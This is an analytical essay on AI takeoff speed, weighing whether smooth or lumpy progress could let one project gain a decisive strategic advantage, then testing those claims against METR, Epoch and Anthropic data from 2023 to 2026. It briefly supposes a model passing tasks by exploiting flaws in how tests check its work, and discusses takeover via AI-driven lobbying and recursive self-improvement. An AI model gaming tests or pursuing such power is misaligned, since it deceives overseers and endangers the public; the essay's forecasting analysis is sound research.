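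A project can get ahead through size as well as luck. If one of the projects with small improvements has 20 per cent more researchers and finds 20 per cent more improvements, after a year it will have about 100 more than its rival and be twice as capable. After two years it will be four times as capable, although no single improvement adds more than 0.7 per cent. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that projects advance at similar rates, or that what one project learns soon reaches the others.

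Barnett's counterexample is the rifle. By his account, rifles got slightly better each decade, and no surprising development suddenly made them extremely useful. Yet nations rich enough to manufacture them had a large advantage over nations that weren't, and western European countries used industrial technology to conquer much of the world. Small improvements can therefore add up to a huge gap in power. The example is weaker evidence about the leading AI companies, because the gap was between industrial countries and the rest, while several industrial countries remained close rivals.

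### What six months is worth

The same lead in time can mean a small or a large lead in capability, depending on how fast capability grows. If one project is *L* months ahead of another on the same curve, and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Value of a lead that stays at six months | Length of a lead that stays at a factor of 1.4 |
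|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

The middle column shows how speed alone can create a wide gap. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of innovations, and both projects improve smoothly. In the last column, by contrast, the leader's advantage in capability stays the same, and faster progress only helps rivals close it sooner.

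In a comment on *Modelling Continuous Progress*, Martin defines a "practical discontinuity" as a single project exploding out of nowhere from the world's point of view. He thinks a jump in the capacity for self-improvement is sufficient for this but not necessary, because a steep enough curve could have the same effect. A secret project six months ahead of trend, with capability doubling monthly, would look like an explosion when it was revealed. AI Impacts would not count it as a moderate discontinuity, which requires being ten years ahead of trend.

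A jump may not be enough to put one project far ahead, either. If the idea behind it is easy to copy and leaks within a week, every project jumps at almost the same time.

One reader thought the two camps disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull ahead, not about how long takeoff would last. Martin replied that this disagreement follows from their views about an abrupt switch to faster growth. That may explain why many people hold the views they do. But by his own definition, two people who both expect a smooth curve can still disagree about whether one project will pull ahead, because one might expect a steeper curve or better-kept secrets.

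### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a smooth takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to be able to take over the world if it chose to. He later restated the argument and corrected it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Takeoff will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster.
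2. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has been enough for a decisive advantage. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough.
3. Leads of that length are reasonably common in technology today, and one could exist in AI.
4. A project could keep its lead for the few years that matter, because one company can guard its ideas for a few years more easily than a whole economy can for decades.

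Kokotajlo still defends the second and third steps, but he found a mistake in his argument for the fourth. He had sometimes measured the lead in ideas and sometimes in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

He explains this with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own ideas. Public discoveries, which help every project, are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal. If the wind provided all the acceleration and took both cars from 10 to 100 metres per second, they would stay 30 metres apart, but the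 gap would fall from 3 seconds to 0.3.

A strong wind speeds up every project, so it doesn't help the leader. A project that is three years ahead at the old pace has three years' worth of secret ideas, but once everyone moves ten times faster, its rivals find as many in about four months. By the second step of the argument, a decisive advantage would then require a three-year lead at the new pace, which equals 30 years of progress at the old one. The project is as far from that as it was before the speedup. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

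How much companies gain from outside research depends on who does the research. Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Companies could also gain less from outside research if their own AI did most of their research. In the earlier example of ten accelerating doublings in 31 months, suppose two companies follow the same curve six months apart and share nothing. The leader is twice as capable as the follower when the follower starts, but 13 times as capable when the leader completes its tenth doubling, even though each improvement is only 0.07 per cent.

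How much leaks would erode such a lead depends on whether they speed up along with AI. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that they might not, because leaking and spying depend partly on people and organisations. If rivals always took six months to learn a secret, the lead would stay at six months and its value would rise as in the middle column of the table, but if leaks sped up in proportion to AI, its value would stay constant. The Manhattan Project is some evidence for slow leaks, since the Soviet Union had spies inside it but didn't test a bomb until 1949. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would be a factor, but wasn't sure that they would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

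Christiano's reply to Kokotajlo was mainly about trade. Projects get money, computing power and access to other people's private innovations by selling what they make. A project that sells nothing falls behind, and it falls behind faster when the economy grows faster. If the rest of the economy doubled every year, a fixed-budget project's share of world spending would fall to an eighth of its original level within three years.

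But a company can earn money and keep its secrets by selling the use of an AI system without revealing how the system works, as search engines do with their algorithms. A government could also tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example by using AI to lobby.

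Imitation is another reason to expect a lead to be weak. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* interprets Christiano as holding that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back fairly well and would soon reach the leader's present level. This is plausible if capability doubles every year, since a runner-up six months behind would be about 70 per cent as capable as the leader. If it doubles every month, the same runner-up would be less than 2 per cent as capable. The argument from imitation therefore depends on the speed of takeoff as well as its smoothness.

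A 64-fold advantage in AI capability also doesn't give a 64-fold advantage in power. As one of Kokotajlo's readers observed, an advantage in software has to turn into some other kind of advantage before it becomes a strategic threat, and factories, armies and laws don't double every month. Hanson's conclusion may well be right, but evidence that innovations are small isn't enough to establish it. The argument also needs evidence about leaks, trade and the pace of takeoff.

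### All eight combinations

Lumpiness, discontinuity and speed can combine in eight ways. In the table below, speed means the rate of progress outside any jump, because otherwise every jump would count as fast.

| Lumpy? | Jump? | Fast? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nuclear weapons: a new source of energy put explosives about 7,000 years ahead of trend, and hydrogen bombs followed within ten years |
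| Yes | Yes | No | The *Great Eastern*: one ship was about 400 years ahead of trend, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years |
| Yes | No | Yes | **Hard to fill.** Imagined: a field makes a thousand improvements a year of very unequal size, and they average out to a smooth curve |
| Yes | No | No | The German economy since the 1970s: a tenth of the patents in one survey held 88 per cent of the value, while total output grew slowly |
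| No | Yes | Yes | **Hard to fill.** Imagined: a technology needs 20 equally important parts before it works at all, and then doubles in performance every month |
| No | Yes | No | The first non-stop transatlantic flight: planes had improved in steps for 16 years before one could cross, and the record then jumped fourfold |
| No | No | Yes | Face-generating networks, 2014 to 2018 |
| No | No | No | Rifles, which got slightly better each decade |

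Some of these placements are debatable. The *Great Eastern* counts as lumpy only if one treats the ship as a single innovation, and a patent's value to its owner isn't the same as its contribution to the economy. The examples still show that none of the three answers implies another.

The two combinations that are hard to find examples for appear in models but not in history. For a lumpy field to progress smoothly and quickly, it needs so many innovations that even the largest barely show up on the progress curve, and nobody seems to have measured the sizes of innovations in such a field. For a field with small innovations to jump and progress rapidly, something such as a technical threshold or secrecy must hold back their effect until they are all in place, and the field must then keep improving quickly.

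Both gaps are in the half of the table where progress is fast. The historical examples in that half are nuclear weapons, which had both lumpy progress and a jump, and face-generating networks, which had neither. This is what we would expect if lumpiness and jumps usually went together in fast-moving fields, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

### Why the claims may belong together

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit writes that people's views about continuity in different dimensions needn't be related in principle, but in practice "seem strongly correlated". For example, someone could expect both a smooth takeoff and a jump in AI's ability to reason generally, but few people seem to. He suggests that once people assume a jump in one important variable, they can often carry that assumption over to others. They soon start thinking in categories, such as weak systems that can't kill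 anyone and strong systems that can.

This is Kulveit's impression of the field, not a survey result. It also concerns continuity in several variables, not lumpiness or speed. But the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano suggests how one belief could determine a person's views on all three.

In September of that year, Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage, and the two then discussed it. Yudkowsky repeatedly objected that the essay assumed away thresholds, such as the point at which a mind becomes general enough to master almost any subject, or the point at which improvements start to compound. Christiano had argued that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky answered with his comparison to a nuclear pile just below and just above its threshold, and thought the mediocre AI might come only a month or an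 hour before the great one.

For someone who believes in such a threshold, the other answers follow naturally. The innovation that takes AI across it has an enormous effect, so it counts as large. The curve jumps, or bends so sharply that the difference hardly matters. Progress is very fast afterwards, and the first project across gets far ahead of the rest. Martin describes a similar chain in his comment. He says that people at MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, expect AI to depend on a few key insights that produce sudden gains, so they treat self-improvement as more or less all-or-nothing and therefore expect takeoff to happen in one system. Someone who doubts the threshold exists, as Christiano does, has no such reason to expect any of these things.

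The best objection to separating the claims is that one hidden fact about AI might determine the answers to all three. If so, people who argue about "fast takeoff" as one thing may be arguing about the right thing, even though the label is vague. Evidence about the threshold would then be more useful than separate evidence about sizes, jumps and speed.

Even on Yudkowsky's view, the claims can be separated. He said in the exchange that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation" compared with the AI technology that came before it, but still broke the trend in Go. That is a jump without lumpiness if one measures innovations by how much new technique they contain, though AlphaGo was a large innovation if one measures them by their effect. He expected no jump in world output until the very end.

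The reason the beliefs are correlated also matters. If they all follow from a view about thresholds, and that view rests on evidence about AI, the correlation may reflect something real. But Kulveit guesses that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from specific observations, so single facts rarely change them, and clever people can reinterpret most facts to fit what they already believe. If he is right, the correlation is evidence about researchers, not about AI.

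Attempts to measure opinion on the debate don't distinguish between these explanations. Alexander reports a small survey by Rafael Harth, who asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agree with Yudkowsky). After the debate, the median moved from 5 to 7. That could mean that people had become more confident about thresholds, jumps or speed, or that they had found Yudkowsky more persuasive. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test fell by about 4 points to 69 per cent. The Metaculus question is much clearer, but it covers only the shape of economic growth.

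The two men also struggled to find a prediction that would separate their views. Alexander says that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so the two worlds look the same until then. They eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. This bet mainly tests how quickly AI masters one kind of task, because an early win could come from one great idea or hundreds of small ones, with or without a threshold.

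Alexander was sceptical about the threshold itself. He argued that anyone who expects self-improvement to start suddenly has to believe either that no AI could do two-thirds of the work of AI research without being able to do all of it, or that AI will pass through the levels in between within hours or days. He doubted the first because interns in many laboratories do much of the work but still need the professor for the hardest parts. He doubted the second because AI that helped programmers write code already existed in 2022 and had probably made research a little easier, but superintelligence did not follow within days.

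When two claims have a common cause, one can be evidence for the other without proving it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a hidden threshold. If there is one, they give a jump an 80 per cent chance and a fast takeoff a 90 per cent chance. If there isn't, they give a jump a 10 per cent chance and a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance. Suppose also that, once they know whether there is a threshold, learning whether the curve will jump wouldn't change their estimate of speed. Overall, they should then give a fast takeoff a 60 per cent chance. Learning that the curve will jump should raise this to 82 per cent, while learning that it will stay smooth should lower it only to 46 per cent.

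## What AI progress since 2023 shows about each claim

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers have tracked most leading AI models on two measures. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores into a single number. Progress on both measures has been fast and has sped up. Neither shows a jump close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, and they don't help much in judging lumpiness.

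### How fast, and on what

METR (2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Over the whole series, which starts in 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year. From 2024 on, it doubled every 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. Other estimates fall in between. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates about tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In mid-2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both gave a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year, though the Institute used a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Over two years, doubling times of 196 days, four months and 89 days give gains of 13-fold, 64-fold and almost 300-fold.

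The newest values are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. According to METR's progress report of February 2026, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16. METR treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a test has only ten tasks that long and a model completes five, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, so its horizon could be far shorter or longer than the estimate.

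Epoch AI's index doesn't have this problem yet. Epoch found that the best score on it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If doubling software efficiency raises the score by 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, those rates correspond to efficiency gains of 3.4-fold and tenfold a year.

The speed-up may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on the index, on METR's horizon and on a set of mathematics tests. On the fourth metric, WeirdML, a straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of task. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before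 the speed-up elsewhere, so the test could have missed a change. But the three metrics that accelerated are based heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Revenue is another measure of speed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total over time. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold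 when the faster company has a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when it has half.

### Anthropic's own pace

The most detailed evidence of a further speed-up is about one company, Anthropic. A team from METR spent 11 weeks in the second half of 2026 examining its internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

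Lorica also gives the main reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

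One likely reason for the lower figure of 1.4 is that Anthropic was catching up. In the public scores that Epoch AI lists, the best Claude model was 3.1 points below the record at the end of September 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record. Between those dates, Anthropic's best score rose 15.6 points, while the record rose 12.5.

The measured speed-up also depends heavily on the end date. Public Claude models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until the release of Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, they gained about 16 points a year. Extending the period by twelve days, to the release of Fable 5, raises that rate to 22. So if only public models are counted, a single good release could account for most of the speed-up.

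Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But this is evidence about progress inside the company, and the public models may not show the same pattern until much later.

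Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than benchmarks show. Those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they are right and progress is only about 1.9 times as fast, then the pace of progress rises with roughly the fourth root of staff productivity. The periods differ, since 12 is the latest reading and 1.9 is an average over a year. Still, the gap suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them, that something other than their own work limits progress, or both.

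### Testing Epoch's records for a discontinuity

AI Impacts' formula uses only the date and score of each record holder, and Epoch's list gives both. The table shows the seven largest steps in the record since GPT-4. The past trend for each step is the average pace from GPT-4 to the previous record holder. Astra's score of 167 comes from Epoch's September 2026 entry on the model.

| New record holder | Released | Points above old record | Time since old record | Ahead of trend by |
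|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 12 weeks | 2 years |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 14 weeks | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.4 | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 8 weeks | 1 month |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 6 weeks | 2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 7 weeks | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.5 | 12 weeks | 2 months |

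The first two were OpenAI's earliest reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Using a different trend rate doesn't make the step to o1 a large jump. It equals five months of progress at the later rate of 15 points a year, or nine months at the earlier rate of 8. Neither figure subtracts the three months between o1-mini and o1. Counting o1-mini and o1 as a single step from the June 2024 record instead gives a gain of 12.7 points, or 3.7 years ahead of trend.

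GPT-4 may have been a bigger step than any of these. It scored 126, while a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scored 113. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 then led for roughly a year, longer than any model since. GPT-3.5 dates from about a year before GPT-4, so if the normal pace is 8 points a year, GPT-4 was about eight months ahead of that pace.

Some of these results arise because there is so little history to extrapolate from. In April 2024 a new version of GPT-4 Turbo beat the record by 1.1 points, well within the index's margin of error. The new version was three years ahead of trend by the formula, because the record had risen by only 0.3 points in the previous year.

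A model would also find it almost impossible to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on this index. The trend is 14 points a year, so a model ten years ahead of it would have to beat the record by more than 140 points. The whole list, from a small chatbot of April 2023 to Claude Fable 5, spans 108 points. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any sense people care about.

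A more sensitive test is whether a new model scores outside the range predicted by the earlier trend. By this test o1 stands out, because it scored 143 when Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning had reached 134 by mid-December 2024, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 129 to 139. GPT-6 Astra scored within the range predicted by Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, which implied about 165 for early September 2026, with an interval of 162 to 171.

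### A benchmark that went from 0.5 to 63 per cent

Progress looks very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. People can solve all of the puzzles, but when the foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on 24 July, and Astra scored 63 per cent on 3 September. On Epoch's index, Opus 5 is 6.6 points ahead of Opus 4.6, and Astra is about 5.4 points ahead of Opus 5.

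The two measures are easier to reconcile than they look. To put models on a common scale, Epoch's mathematics index uses the formula

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, scores stay near zero while θ is well below b, shoot up as it passes b, and level off near 100 per cent. Steady gains in ability then add equal amounts to the log odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1−p)), where p is the score.

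The log odds of the three ARC-AGI-3 scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rose by about 1.1 a month between March and July and by about 1.0 a month between July and September. On this scale Astra was slightly behind the earlier pace, although the raw score had more than doubled in six weeks. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show a jump.

The software around the model, called a harness, makes an even bigger difference than the scale. It passes the puzzles to the model, returns the model's moves and manages what the model can remember. Astra scored 63 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure. A plot of 99.9 after Opus 5's 30 would show a rise of 70 points in six weeks, but more than half of that rise comes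 from changing the harness.

Rules about cheating can have a similar effect. Suppose a model honestly completes half of eight-hour tasks and 35 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. It also passes a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise fail by exploiting flaws in how the test checks its work. If cheating counts as failure, the model's time horizon is eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the model passes 51 per cent of the sixteen-hour tasks, so its horizon is just over sixteen hours. The difference is four months of progress at the recent pace. If earlier models rarely cheated, a chart that counts cheating as success will show a jump that doesn't appear when cheating counts as failure.

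Finally, models improve unevenly, so whether a new model shows a gain over the last one can depend on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared Astra with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 69 per cent against Sol's 60 on automating business workflows, and 31 against 27 on reasoning about professional documents. But on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra rated about 45 Elo points lower, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would beat Sol's about 44 per cent of the time.

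### Did the rate jump in 2024?

Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace in 2024, so the remaining question about continuity is whether that change was sudden. When Epoch looks for a single break in the record, it finds one in April 2024. Its more recent analysis instead fits one line to reasoning models and another to all other models, which puts the change in September. This pair of lines predicted later results best across the three metrics that accelerated.

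The two lines distinguish a jump in level from a jump in rate. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the old line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate of just over 6 points a year. The reasoning line then rose by 14 points a year. By June 2026 it was 18 points above where the old line would have been, a lead of nearly three years. About three-quarters of that lead came from the faster rate.

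Epoch's index has risen a little over twice as fast as before, which is a mild change by historical standards. Land-speed records rose about 90 times as fast after the first jet-propelled vehicles, and the record temperature for superconductors rose 14 times as fast after a discovery in 1987.

The acceleration may have been gradual rather than a sudden break. Epoch also tried curves that accelerate smoothly, and on any one metric several of them predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The old pace is uncertain too, because GPT-4 scored unusually high for its time. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by 3 points a year. Starting a year earlier, with GPT-3.5, gives about 7.5. The acceleration in the second half of 2024 therefore looks much sharper when measured from GPT-4. The data support a doubling of the pace fairly well, but they don't show whether it took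 a few months or a couple of years.

### What a model release hides

Lumpiness is harder to judge, because nobody outside the companies seems to know how much each innovation contributed to these models. The Transformer and reasoning models are the usual candidates for large innovations, but the Transformer dates from 2017, so progress since 2023 can't show how much it contributed.

Studies of algorithmic progress usually measure software as a whole. In its work on a common scale for benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated how much of the gain in capability came from larger training runs and credited the rest to better software. Each year, developers needed about a sixth of the computing power they had needed the year before to reach the same capability. One idea that cuts the requirement sixfold would produce this result, and so would 180 ideas that each improve efficiency by 1 per cent. The method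 can't distinguish between these cases because it measures only the gain left over after accounting for computing power.

Model releases don't provide much evidence, because companies put everything they have learned since the last model into the next one. OpenAI says Astra combines years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces better coding, reasoning and vision, up to 30 per cent faster output and a lower price.

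Some pairs of models come closer to isolating one innovation. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model on the same day, one trained to reason and one not. The reasoning version scores 5.7 points higher on Epoch's index. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scores 6.6 points higher than its earlier model V3, which uses the same base network. A third pair, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash series, differs by only 1 point, but the scores are too uncertain for that difference to mean much.

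If reasoning is worth about 6 points, it accounts for a little under a fifth of the 32 points that the record gained between June 2024 and June 2026. That is a large share for one innovation, but it leaves four-fifths of the gain unexplained. The public evidence is consistent with the rest coming from hundreds of tiny improvements, which would make the effective number of innovations about 29, or from one other idea, which would make it 1.4.

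Even the figure of a fifth depends on how one assigns credit. Reasoning models also improved faster after their introduction, and if reasoning gets credit for the whole difference between Epoch's two lines, its share rises to more than half. But the later improvements to reasoning models were innovations too. "Reasoning" may itself be several innovations, since Epoch points out that within a few months companies started giving models more computing power to answer questions, using much more reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning.

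The companies know more, but they have reasons to keep it private. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that revealing what drives the company's speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. Companies therefore most want to protect the evidence that would settle whether progress is lumpy.

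### Different readings of the same record

Much of the current disagreement is about speed. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings show progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. He writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could arrive in less than a year. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

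Others had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

"METR Time Horizons" instead attributes the acceleration since 2024 to companies rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. That share can't grow forever, so the post expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, though it still gives a median of three years until AGI. On this view the acceleration is partly a one-off gain, whereas Mowshowitz sees it as the start of a feedback loop. Both views fit the data up to early 2026. METR's finding that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's later speed-up favours the feedback loop,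 but most of the evidence for that finding is redacted.

The record does less to settle the older argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to improve without large jumps, and on Epoch's index it has. But smooth progress also fits Yudkowsky's view if AI hasn't yet reached his threshold. Christiano's test for slow takeoff is also still unresolved, because world output is growing by only about 3 per cent a year.
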